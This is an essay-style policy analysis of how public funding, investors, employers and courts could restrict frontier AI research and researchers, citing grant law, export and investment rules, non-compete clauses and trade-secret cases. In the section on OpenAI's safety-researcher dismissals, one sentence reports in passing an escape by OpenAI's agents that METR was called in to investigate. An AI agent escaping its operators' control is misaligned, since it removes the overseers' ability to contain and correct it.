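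Ball puts more weight on liability. He wants every AI agent tied to a person whom victims can sue or prosecutors can charge. The hobbyist could leave his agent running overnight, but he would be responsible if it broke into a stranger's computer. Ball admits the technology for tying agents to people is not yet good enough.

Wheeler would go further and create a new federal agency to set standards for the effects of AI products, whoever made them. His model is how the Federal Communications Commission regulated Tickle Me Elmo, a talking toy that gave off a weak radio signal. The commission required the signal to meet a standard but did not tell the manufacturer how to design the toy. Wheeler would also require developers of the most powerful models to have testers look for risks. He thinks a government can require this without licensing anyone.

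These measures suit limited, traceable harms much better than catastrophes, because a company cannot pay more in damages than it owns, and a rule on products may not cover a dangerous model that its developer never sells. Horowitz would wait for problems to appear before regulating them. In the 2024 podcast that Techdirt quotes, he compares acting earlier to outlawing cars because somebody might one day build one that goes 500 miles an hour. Andrea Miotti would reply that a superintelligent system might leave nobody able to regulate it afterwards. Wheeler's agency could address part of that worry by testing models during development, but its inspectors would then be supervising research, which Andreessen and Horowitz want to keep free of regulation.

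## The case for steering through public funding

Governments pay for much of the world's academic research, so they can influence what scientists work on without prosecuting or licensing anyone. Funding can also attract people to work that governments want done, which criminal penalties cannot do.

### Refusing a grant is not a ban

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main American funder of academic computer science. It receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and makes about 8,300 awards, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access while disallowing grant funds*. It therefore turns down about four proposals in five, but the rejected applicants can still legally pursue their projects. They can try again, ask a foundation, join a company or work unpaid.

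American courts give officials wide freedom to choose what to fund. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court let an arts agency consider "decency" when awarding grants, although courts would almost certainly have struck down a law banning indecent art. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), it let the government bar federally funded family-planning projects from advising patients on abortion, though doctors could still give that advice outside those projects.

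The government has much less power over what grant recipients say outside the project. In *FCC v. League of Women Voters* (1984), the court struck down a law that stopped public broadcasters from airing editorials if they took certain federal grants. Under that law, a station that got 1 per cent of its income from those grants could not use the other 99 per cent to express an opinion. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the court rejected a rule that groups fighting HIV with American money must adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government could decide what its programme paid for but could not use the money to dictate a recipient's beliefs. Foreign organisations have less protection, because the court held in 2020 that the groups' foreign affiliates could not claim the same right.

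NSF could therefore probably refuse to fund research on cheaper training, or fund AI projects only if they include safety tests. It could not require a professor to sign a statement against superintelligence to get a grant.

It is less clear whether NSF could require professors to give up privately funded work on frontier models. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court let Congress withhold money from universities that refused to give military recruiters equal access to students, because the condition regulated what universities did, not what they said. A court might view a condition against large training runs the same way. A condition against publishing a training method would be much harder to defend, since publishing is speech.

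Officials also may not cut off money to punish someone's views. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that the Trump administration had illegally retaliated against Harvard by ending about $2.2 billion in research grants, and the government appealed. Even a researcher with a good case can have difficulty getting a grant back, because a Supreme Court order in August 2025 sent many disputes over canceled grants to a court that can award money but generally cannot order an agency to restore the grant.

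### American rules on foreign ties

Since May 2024, NSF has excluded members of "malign foreign talent recruitment programs" from senior roles on the projects it funds. These programs, backed by certain foreign governments or institutions, reward scientists for things like handing over research without permission or hiding the arrangement.

Under NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025), a professor who applies for a grant to study language models must take security training within the 12 months before she applies and certify that she does not belong to a malign foreign talent recruitment programme. If she wins the grant and leads the project, she must certify this again every year. She and her university must keep copies of any foreign contracts in case NSF asks for them. The university must also report support of $50,000 or more from any source associated with China, Russia, Iran or North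 Korea. The Agriculture Department and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, require similar certifications, according to the University of Oregon's *Foreign Talent Programs*.

These rules depend on what a person has agreed to do, whereas the deemed-export rule depends on nationality. They bar an American who has such an agreement from leading an NSF project, but not a Chinese citizen without one.

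On 8 July 2026, NSF announced a much broader restriction in a letter to researchers, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. It said it would stop funding research done with any organisation on a set of government blacklists, or with that organisation's employees. While the grant lasted, senior researchers would also have to give up any job with a listed organisation and any research money from one. NSF had previously decided such cases individually, according to Quaggin (2026), *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions*. NSF planned to introduce the ban during the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

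The lists contain hundreds of leading Chinese universities, laboratories and other institutions, according to an extract from the journal Science in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists*. The letter bans joint work only on the project that NSF funds, which is somewhat narrower than Science's description of the policy as a ban on nearly all collaboration between NSF-funded scientists and Chinese institutions. A professor could still write a separate paper with a colleague in Beijing, as long as she took no job or research money from the colleague's university.

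She might decide not to risk it. Steptoe's *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*, a law firm's guide, points out that NSF has not defined "research collaboration", which might include sharing data or hosting a visitor. A university that knowingly or recklessly signs a false certificate could be liable under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses. Compliance staff at UCSF, a Californian university, also note that the blacklists serve different purposes, so a listing does not by itself mean that an institution has stolen research.

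Security checks take up research time and money. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025), former White House science adviser Kelvin Droegemeier said that administration of all kinds already takes nearly half of researchers' time. Norbert Holtkamp of the Hoover Institution argued that delays from security measures help rival countries catch up.

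### The frozen grant rule

The White House budget office wants similar limits across the whole government. On 29 May 2026, it and 41 other agencies proposed new grant rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). One clause would forbid spending federal money on collaboration with "covered" foreign countries or entities, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Proposed Rule Would Fundamentally Impact Federal Grant and Financial Assistance Framework* (2026). Agencies could also suspend any grant for up to 90 days if they judged that to be in their interest, according to Akin Gump's *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes*.

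The proposal drew almost half a million responses, and opponents threatened to sue (Roll Call, *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules*, 2026). Congress then blocked the rule in a temporary spending law, which passed the Senate by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48 (Nonprofit Brief, *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law*, 2026). Trump signed the law on 2 September. The block expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it.

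*Protecting Research in the Final Stretch of 2026* (Ngun, 2026) reports that several agencies have already adopted parts of the proposed rule, including political review of grants before approval and new limits on international work. Ngun, who works for an advocacy group that opposes the rule, also reports that NSF scaled back some of its changes. Officials can rewrite grant terms much faster than Congress can pass a criminal law. That speed is useful if a new danger appears, but it also makes it easier for an administration to favour its allies.

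### Chinese institutions in Horizon Europe

Horizon Europe is the European Union's research programme, worth roughly €93 billion over seven years. In 2023 the EU barred Chinese organisations from the programme's innovation projects, which develop nearly finished products. In 2026 it extended the ban to most research projects, as *Here’s how EU research participation rules are changing, starting this year* (2026) explains. Corvinus University's *Key changes in the Horizon Europe 2026-2027 Work Programme* lists artificial intelligence among the subjects the ban covers.

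The European Commission's *Horizon Europe Work Programme 2026-2027 General Annexes* (2026) bars organisations established in China from closed projects in any role, even as unpaid partners or subcontractors, unless officials grant an exception. These organisations can still join many projects on climate, farming and culture, but universities supervised by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology cannot take part in the programme at all. The Commission says it is concerned that Chinese laws and policies encourage the transfer of European inventions to China.

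Eligibility depends on where an organisation is established, so a Chinese computer scientist employed by a university in Munich can work on a Horizon AI project that her former university in Shanghai cannot join. The rule keeps EU money and formal partnerships away from Chinese institutions while letting European universities recruit staff from them. It does little to address the fear that Beijing might pressure a researcher through relatives in China.

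Britain relies more on universities' own judgement. UK Research and Innovation, its main public research funder, expects the institutions it supports to check their foreign partners and manage the risks.

### Barring people for misconduct

Funders can also disqualify named individuals. American agencies can "debar" a scientist who fakes results, making them ineligible for grants and contracts from any federal agency, usually for up to three years but longer in serious cases. Eric Poehlman, who invented data on ageing and obesity at the University of Vermont, accepted a lifetime bar on federal research money in 2005. China imposed a similar penalty on He Jiankui after he created gene-edited babies.

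For an academic who lives on grants, debarment from public funding is close to losing a licence, and it requires no new profession or exam. A funder could extend it to AI researchers who hide dangerous test results. It would mean little to an engineer whose employer needs no grants, and it did not stop He Jiankui from finding other backers for his new laboratory.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

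The United States has already used funding to stop research that officials considered too dangerous. One example is gain-of-function experiments, which give a germ new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals. Some scientists do these experiments to learn which viruses might cause the next pandemic, while others fear that a laboratory accident could start one.

On 17 October 2014 the White House announced that the government would release no new money for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous or more transmissible through the air in mammals. It asked scientists already doing such work, whoever paid for it, to stop voluntarily. Francis Collins, then director of the NIH, later said that the pause had stopped 21 projects. The NIH made exceptions for ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Scientists had complained that the pause halted useful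 work, including efforts to adapt MERS to mice for testing vaccines and drugs.

The pause did not oblige anyone without federal money to stop, so a company or a foreign laboratory with its own funds could legally have continued the same experiments. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and began requiring a special review before funding the riskiest projects.

That review had the same gap. In 2022 scientists at Boston University put the spike protein of the omicron variant onto an early strain of the Covid virus. The hybrid killed 80 per cent of the infected mice, while the early strain killed all of them. The NIH asked why the university had not consulted it. The university replied that it did not have to, because it had paid for the experiments itself, although federal grants had helped to develop the tools.

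Trump went further on 5 May 2025 with an executive order on biological research. It ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. Officials missed the 120-day deadline for that policy. By July the NIH had flagged about 40 projects, some of them on tuberculosis, which the 2014 pause had not covered.

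The order also tries to influence research that the government does not fund. Grant recipients must certify that they do not take part in certain dangerous research abroad, even when someone else funds it, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. This condition concerns experiments, so it is easier to defend than the requirement that HIV groups adopt a policy on prostitution. For American laboratories that receive no federal money, the order could only tell officials to draw up a strategy and propose new laws where they lacked the power to act.

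An AI funding pause could begin as quickly as the biology pause did, and it would stop some university projects. But it would miss more of the most dangerous work, because companies that need no grants build the frontier models, whereas universities that depend on the NIH do much of the research on dangerous viruses.

### Paying people to join

Public money can also bring people into AI research and steer those already there towards safety. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with a budget of about £66 million a year, tests advanced models and pays outside researchers. In July 2025 it opened the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems do what people intend. By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, partly with money from AI companies, and had chosen its first 60 projects, from eight countries. It is too early to know whether the grants drew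 new people into the field or paid existing specialists to continue.

The best-known training programme for AI safety, MATS, relies mainly on philanthropy. It pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for several months and pays them a stipend. Fewer than half of its early participants replied to a 2024 survey, and 78 per cent of those who did were working on AI safety. People who had left the field may have been less likely to answer. The survey also had no comparison group. Many participants were already keen on AI safety when they applied, and some would have found a way in without help.

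Getting established scientists to change direction appears to be expensive. The economist Kyle Myers found that when the NIH offered medical researchers money for particular topics, it took a substantial amount to move a scientist even slightly away from their usual work. Fellowships for students may be a cheaper way to steer a field, since students have not yet chosen a speciality. NSF offered 1,500 graduate research fellowships in 2025, down from about 2,000 in 2024. Only American citizens, nationals and permanent residents can hold one, so foreign doctoral students have to find other support. The EU is trying to attract foreign researchers through its "Choose Europe" scheme, which the current Horizon programme expands, according to EUbusiness' *14 billion funding for Horizon Europe research and innovation*.

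Governments can also give researchers access to computers. In January 2024 NSF and its partners began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives academics computing time, data and models and has supported several hundred projects. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips. If one job used all of them at full speed, leaving none for other users, it could reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, in about three weeks. The San Francisco engineer's run of 10²⁶ operations would take about seven months.

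The owner of a public supercomputer has more control than a body that only awards grants, because it can refuse a particular experiment or stop one that is already running. It can also screen users. The Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories, turns down about 10 per cent of foreigners' requests for access to its sites, according to a speaker at the National Academies workshop. But researchers who are turned away can still rent chips from a cloud company if they can afford them.

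### How much of AI does public money pay for?

American agencies outside defence planned to spend roughly $3.3 billion on AI research in fiscal year 2025, including about $700 million from NSF. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported about $91 billion of capital spending in 2025. The two amounts are not directly comparable, because much of Alphabet's spending paid for data centres that serve customers. But if even a tenth of it supported the development of new models, Alphabet alone would have spent almost three times as much as those agencies planned to. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects that year.

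Europe's public funds are also small by this standard. The main Horizon programme for 2026 and 2027 has €14 billion in total for all subjects, from cancer to farming, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European Commission adopts main Horizon Europe Work Programme for 2026–2027* (2025). The programme's call for using AI in science is worth €90 million.

Governments buy AI as well as fund research, but they are rarely a leading company's most important customer. The contract in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million, while the company's annual sales were running at about $14 billion, so it could afford to refuse. A smaller company that depended on defence work might well have given in.

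Public funders have far more influence over universities than over AI companies, so they could influence a doctoral student who finds a way to halve the cost of training. Her funder could decline to support that line of research, and without a stipend or university chips she might choose another topic. This would give the Machine Intelligence Research Institute part of what it wants from Article VIII without making her work a crime. But she could instead take the idea to an AI company, which would probably pay her more and might keep the method secret. Economists have studied whether American limits on stem-cell funding similarly moved research elsewhere.

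Ending all public grants would not affect the hobbyist. It would no longer affect the engineer in San Francisco either, although a grant may well have paid for her doctorate.

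## The case for steering through investors and employers

An engineer can do frontier AI work without a government grant, but someone has to pay her salary and buy the chips. If only a few companies and investors can afford both, they can decide who does that work. They don't need a new law to do this, and they can turn a person away without proving anything in court.

### What frontier work costs

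The San Francisco engineer's training run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours on H100 chips working at 40 per cent of their top speed. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to about $140 million. Experiments add a great deal to this cost. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and that the final training runs of its released models took up only a minority of it.

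Epoch AI had earlier estimated that staff made up 29 to 49 per cent of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4. Competition for staff has since become fierce. In 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some OpenAI employees signing bonuses of $100 million. More ordinary jobs also pay well. In 2026 Mechanize, a start-up that builds training exercises for AI models, advertised a research engineer job paying $500,000 alongside an episode of the podcast Manifold. In that episode Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype and an early investor in AI companies, put the world's spending on AI infrastructure, including energy, at roughly $1 trillion a year.

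Few organisations can raise money on this scale. Much of it is venture capital, which investors put into young private companies in return for shares. By the end of June 2026 OpenAI had raised $181.9 billion and Anthropic $124.3 billion, according to PitchBook (2026), a company that tracks such deals. Digital Applied (2026), using Crunchbase data, reports that AI companies took about 80 per cent of all venture capital worldwide in the first quarter of the year. Four companies received almost two-thirds of the worldwide total. CryptoRank's *These 3 Charts Show How Venture Capital Has Concentrated At The Top* (2026) lists them as OpenAI ($122 billion), Anthropic ($30 billion), xAI ($20 billion) and the self-driving taxi company Waymo ($16 billion). Anthropic's $30 billion was about nine times what American civilian agencies had planned to spend on AI research in a year.

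An engineer who wants to build a frontier model has only a handful of possible employers. Still, one employer's refusal may make no difference, because another could hire the engineer.

### Would enough investors refuse?

An investor who thinks a company is dangerous can decline to fund it. The company will then ask someone else.

Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that 50 investors could each afford to fund a new AI company, and that a campaign gives each a 90 per cent chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The company goes without money only if all 50 refuse, and the chance of that is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If the campaign instead gives each investor a 99 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all 50 refuse rises to about 61 per cent, so the company would still get funded about two times in five.

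The number of investors matters as much as their opinions. If only five could afford the deal, and each independently had a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the company would be left without money 59 per cent of the time. Venture capital has become more concentrated. PitchBook's *AI Megadeals and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) found that funds of $500 million or more held nearly 59 per cent of the money that venture firms had yet to invest, up from about 40 per cent a decade earlier.

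Real investors also watch one another, so their decisions are not independent. A famous firm's refusal to invest can scare others away, but it can also lower the share price, which makes the shares a better bargain for anyone who doesn't share the firm's concerns. Google and Meta can pay for frontier models out of their advertising profits, without needing outside investors who might refuse.

### Conditions, board seats and votes

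Investors can also attach conditions to their money. The contract might give them a seat on the board or a veto over certain decisions, or release the money in stages as the company passes safety tests. A struggling company may accept such terms, but one with many willing investors can set its own. According to the Financial Times, OpenAI asked investors in its 2024 funding round not to back several rivals, including Anthropic and xAI. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, did get a condition into its 2025 deal with OpenAI. OpenAI would receive less money unless it finished restructuring its for-profit business by the end of the year, a condition unrelated to safety.

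The cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic but received non-voting shares. Anthropic has also given the power to choose most of its directors to a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg controls about 60 per cent of the votes, so the other shareholders could not outvote him even if they all agreed.

In 2024 Apple's shareholders voted on a proposal for a report on the company's use of AI and its ethical guidelines. It failed with 37.5 per cent of the vote, which is high for a proposal that management opposed. American companies can usually ignore such proposals even when they pass. Shareholders may soon get votes at more of the leading developers, though most people who buy the shares will presumably want a profit. In June 2026 PitchBook estimated that Anthropic had a 77 per cent chance of selling shares to the public within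 a year, and OpenAI 89 per cent.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board took the much more drastic step of dismissing Altman as chief executive for not being "consistently candid" with its members. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. The directors had the legal power to remove him, but the staff could take their skills to Microsoft, which had plenty of chips.

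### What Jaan Tallinn's money bought

Tallinn invested in AI companies because he was afraid of what they might build. He told Semafor that he wanted to "displace money that doesn't care" (*The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*). By 2023 he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 start-ups. He joined DeepMind's board, although his fund owned only about 1 per cent of the company, and he led Anthropic's first big funding round, worth $124 million.

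He had doubts about Anthropic from the start. He was glad to see a company that focused on safety, but worried that a new competitor might speed up the race. He turned down a seat on its board and argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who he thought would represent his concerns.

"Plan A failed," Tallinn told Semafor in 2023. The Future of Life Institute, which he co-founded, had just published a letter calling for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI, and Anthropic and other companies he had funded did not sign it. He still considered Anthropic the most safety-conscious developer, but he was no longer sure that anyone should be doing such work. He wanted governments to cap the compute used in training. In 2026 he told Manifold that each stakeholder had "less and less voice" as Anthropic grew. He was pleased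 that the company had held back its Mythos model, but said he had played no direct part in the decision.

Tallinn has argued that refusing to invest in Anthropic would have changed little, because its founders could easily have raised the money elsewhere. That is plausible, but it also weakens the case for investing to gain influence, since founders who can easily replace an investor have little reason to do what that investor wants.

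His better defence may be that he tries to invest in AI and spend the profits on making it safe. Grants from a fund he supports rose from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024. But he roughly estimates that the world spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, under a thousandth of what it spends on AI infrastructure.

An investment can also look like an endorsement. In 2017, the charitable funder Open Philanthropy made a $30 million grant to OpenAI. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter worried that the grant had encouraged people who cared about safety to take jobs at OpenAI, where they might do harm. The same commenter guessed that their presence had been good on balance, because they gained influence and did safety work, but this guess can't be tested.

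### American money in Chinese AI

The United States requires investors to refuse some investments in China. Since January 2025, Treasury rules have forbidden Americans to invest in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, the same threshold as in the Sanders–Casar bill. The limit is 10²⁴ for models trained mainly on biological data. Americans also may not fund Chinese AI of any size meant for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use. Investors must notify the Treasury if a model falls below these limits but took more than 10²³ operations to train.

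The rules apply to American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. An American who manages a fund in Singapore may not direct it into a deal that would be illegal for her personally. The rules exempt most publicly traded shares. Wilful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. The Treasury was concerned about the advice, contacts and prestige that American investors bring, as well as their money.

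In December 2025 Congress wrote the programme into law and extended it to other countries, including Russia and Iran. It gave the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations.

DeepSeek shows that such limits can matter little to a company with domestic funding. Its V3 model, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, based on its published size and training data. An American could probably have invested in the company the following month, provided they notified the Treasury. But DeepSeek did not need American money, because High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder, was paying for the research.

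The thresholds can also miss companies that build products on other people's models. In 2025 the American firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in Manus, the agent company whose sale to Meta was later blocked by China. Treasury officials reportedly asked whether the rules applied, but Manus relied largely on models that others had trained.

### Hiring, access and dismissal

Employers have more direct control over researchers than investors do. They choose whom to hire and which unreleased models each person may see. American employers can generally dismiss someone for any reason except those the law specifically forbids, such as race or national origin. California also bars employers from controlling their staff's political activities. But a company can usually reject an applicant because she wants to build AI more slowly than the company does. If an employee on an H-1B visa loses her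 job, she normally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave the country.

A company can also halt a line of research without firing anyone, by giving its computing chips to another team. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a new team that would work on controlling superintelligence. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, resigned the following May and wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI disbanded the team, and Leike joined Anthropic to do similar work.

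In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three violated clear policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out.

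Korbak said the company told him the reason for his departure was how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate its agents' escape in July. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believed OpenAI had put its short-term corporate interests ahead of safety. The three feared that the company's messages about their departure had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly.

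Both accounts agree that the dispute involved information. OpenAI did not specify what the researchers had disclosed, so an outsider cannot tell whether they were careless with secrets or the company used a secrecy rule to get rid of awkward employees. A court might have to settle a similar question about xAI. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports a lawsuit by an engineer who says xAI fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot, Grok.

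California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, gives some protection to employees who assess catastrophic risks if they report a serious danger to the state attorney general, federal officials or certain people inside the company. Outside evaluators such as METR are not on that list, so the law may not help a researcher whose employer decides he told METR too much.

A dismissed researcher loses access to one company's models and chips but can remain in the field. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak, an accusation he disputed. He then started an investment fund that managed more than $1.5 billion by the following year.

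Employers could shut someone out more thoroughly if they acted together, but competition law makes that risky. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Apple, Google, Intel and three other companies over agreements not to approach one another's staff. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a claim by employees. If AI companies agreed to blacklist an engineer, they could face similar lawsuits, even if they thought the engineer was dangerous.

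### Non-compete clauses and paid leave

A company may also try to control where its staff go next by using a non-compete clause, a contract term that stops an employee from joining a rival for a set time. In April 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using such clauses in Britain. They typically lasted six months for engineers working on its Gemini models and up to a year for some senior researchers. The company kept paying some people during that time. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that every week a DeepMind employee contacted him in despair about how to get out. Google said it used the clauses selectively.

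English courts will enforce a non-compete clause only if it protects a legitimate business interest and goes no further than reasonably necessary. A judge might accept a six-month clause for someone who knows how the next Gemini model works, but refuse it for a junior programmer who doesn't. The government consulted from November 2025 to February 2026 on options that included limiting the length of non-competes and banning them completely. No change appears to have taken effect by December 2026.

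In California, almost all non-compete clauses are void, regardless of where the employee signed the contract. A Gemini engineer in Mountain View can leave and start at OpenAI within days, while a colleague in London with the same knowledge may have to wait six months. Economists have used differences like this to study whether enforcing non-competes causes researchers to move elsewhere.

The United States has no general federal ban on non-compete clauses. The Federal Trade Commission adopted one in April 2024, but a judge in Texas struck it down that August, before it took effect. The commission dropped its appeal in September 2025 and now challenges individual employers, so whether a clause is enforceable depends mostly on state law. Chinese law allows non-compete clauses of up to two years for senior managers, senior technical staff and others with a duty of confidentiality, as long as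 the employer pays them every month.

### The order against Xuechen Li

California companies that want to stop someone from helping a rival usually rely on trade-secret law to seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something. Federal law allows injunctions against actual or threatened misuse of secrets, but a judge may not use one simply to keep a person out of a job. Any conditions the judge places on the job must rest on evidence of threatened misuse, not merely on what the person knows.

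Many states let a company argue that a former employee will inevitably use its trade secrets in a similar job. California's courts reject this theory because it would in effect restore non-compete clauses, as *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, explains.

The order that xAI won against its former engineer Xuechen Li still came close to a ban on work. Li had accepted a job at OpenAI by 1 August 2025. xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on 28 August, accused him of taking its entire code base and made claims including breach of his confidentiality agreement. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports that xAI also alleged he had confessed in two meetings and a handwritten note, but had changed the password to an important account that held some of the files. The FBI had searched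 his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued.

Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary order on 2 September, after Li's lawyer conceded that one would be issued. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) barred Li from any role involving generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor of xAI. He also could not discuss generative AI with those companies' employees, suppliers or customers, which, read literally, included everyone with a ChatGPT subscription. Li had to hand over his existing devices and accounts for up to 14 days, though he could buy new ones.

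Both restrictions were to last until xAI confirmed that all its confidential information in Li's possession had been deleted. The order would expire on 7 October unless the judge extended it or the parties agreed to extend it. Until then xAI, which was suing Li, had a good deal of control over when he could work. Li was also under criminal investigation and had a constitutional right not to incriminate himself. But if he refused to identify an account, xAI could hardly confirm that the account contained none of its files.

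Lin later let Li invoke that right question by question, and the court scheduled a hearing on a longer injunction for 2 December 2025. It is unclear from published accounts whether the restrictions lasted until then or how the suit against him ended. OpenAI did withdraw its offer, so Li lost the job after an order that was initially set to last five weeks. He could still work on other kinds of AI, or study generative AI on his own.

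The order also made it harder for xAI to sue OpenAI. Because Li never started there, xAI could not plausibly claim that OpenAI had used anything he took. Lin dismissed the suit against OpenAI in February 2026, writing that allegations about the company's own conduct were "notably absent", according to Courthouse News' *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft*. She dismissed an amended version for good in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* reports that she considered it routine for a recruiter to ask about a candidate's past projects.

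It is hard to prove that stolen code helped build a rival's model, because outsiders usually cannot see what went into it. By comparison, a company whose customer list is stolen can see a competitor calling its customers. An AI company therefore has a strong reason to act against a departing engineer before the new employer can use any stolen code.

Other recent orders have restricted the use of information instead of jobs. In December 2025 the start-up Juries.ai and a co-founder it had dismissed agreed to a permanent injunction barring him from using its proprietary information, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Jury Simulator Cofounder Blocked From Using Trade Secrets* (2025). Such orders can still be hard to obey. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) describes a former employee who left AI agents running after a judge had barred him from using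 his old employer's information. The agents had been built with that information or still had access to it, and the court did not accept that their actions were separate from his own.

### When a company's interests match the public's

Companies use these powers mainly to protect their business, but this sometimes protects other people too. If a model could help criminals break into hospitals, the public has as much reason as the developer to want its weights kept from thieves. A company may also hold back a risky model because it fears lawsuits or embarrassment. Tallinn hopes that when one developer does so, its rivals will feel less pressure to hurry.

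But he also says the leading companies are in a cutthroat race and want AI to speed up their own research as much as possible. A company in that position will pay the most for engineers who can make its models more capable, and those are the engineers a campaigner against superintelligence would stop first. It may see a safety researcher who asks for a delay as a nuisance, or one who talks to outsiders as a threat.

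People have few ways to object when investors or employers restrict their work. A rejected applicant may never hear why, and employers have no duty to apply the same standard to everyone. DeepMind could keep a Gemini engineer on paid leave for a year, which would please people who want AI to develop more slowly, but it could also do that to a researcher who had found a dangerous fault in the model and wanted to work on it elsewhere.

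## Would courts uphold a ban on doing AI research?

A researcher can challenge a government ban in court, though she has few ways to object if her employer shuts her out. Her chances would depend on what the government had forbidden. If a doctoral student found a way to halve the cost of training, officials could forbid her to publish the method, forbid experiments and training runs that use it, require a licence for such work, or exclude her from AI research by name or as a member of a group. American judges would probably strike down most bans on publishing, but uphold a limit on large training runs or a sensible licensing law. Their view of an exclusion would depend heavily on whom it targeted and which branch of government had ordered it.

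No American court appears to have ruled on any of these measures for AI research, so lawyers must argue from older cases about encryption, hydrogen bombs, doctors and Communists. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, analyse two policies in detail: requiring official approval for AI models and classifying AI research as an official secret. Their work on speech applies directly to a ban on publishing, and their work on fair procedure is useful for personal licences, but they say little about whom the law may keep out of a job. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wrote the draft treaty. Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the institute's page for the paper, calls the paper a starting point and says the subject is outside the expertise of the team that supervised it.

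### Which parts of an AI system are speech?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars Congress from abridging the freedom of speech, but not from regulating dangerous machines. Whether courts would uphold a ban on AI research therefore depends a lot on whether they see the research as more like speech or more like building a machine.

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed permission to publish a paper and two computer programs describing it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that even the paper needed an export licence. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled two to one in his favour. The majority found that cryptographers use source code, the form of a program that people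 write and read, to express ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It rejected the argument that code loses its protection as speech because it can also control a computer.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion that September, less than five months after the ruling, and voted to rehear the case with a larger panel. The government then relaxed its encryption rules, and the rehearing never took place.

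Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *Junger v. Daley*, he also worried that export rules on encryption might stop him from admitting foreign students to his class. In his case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but said that national security can outweigh this protection. The court compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people can't. It sent the case back to a lower court without deciding whether the export rules were valid.

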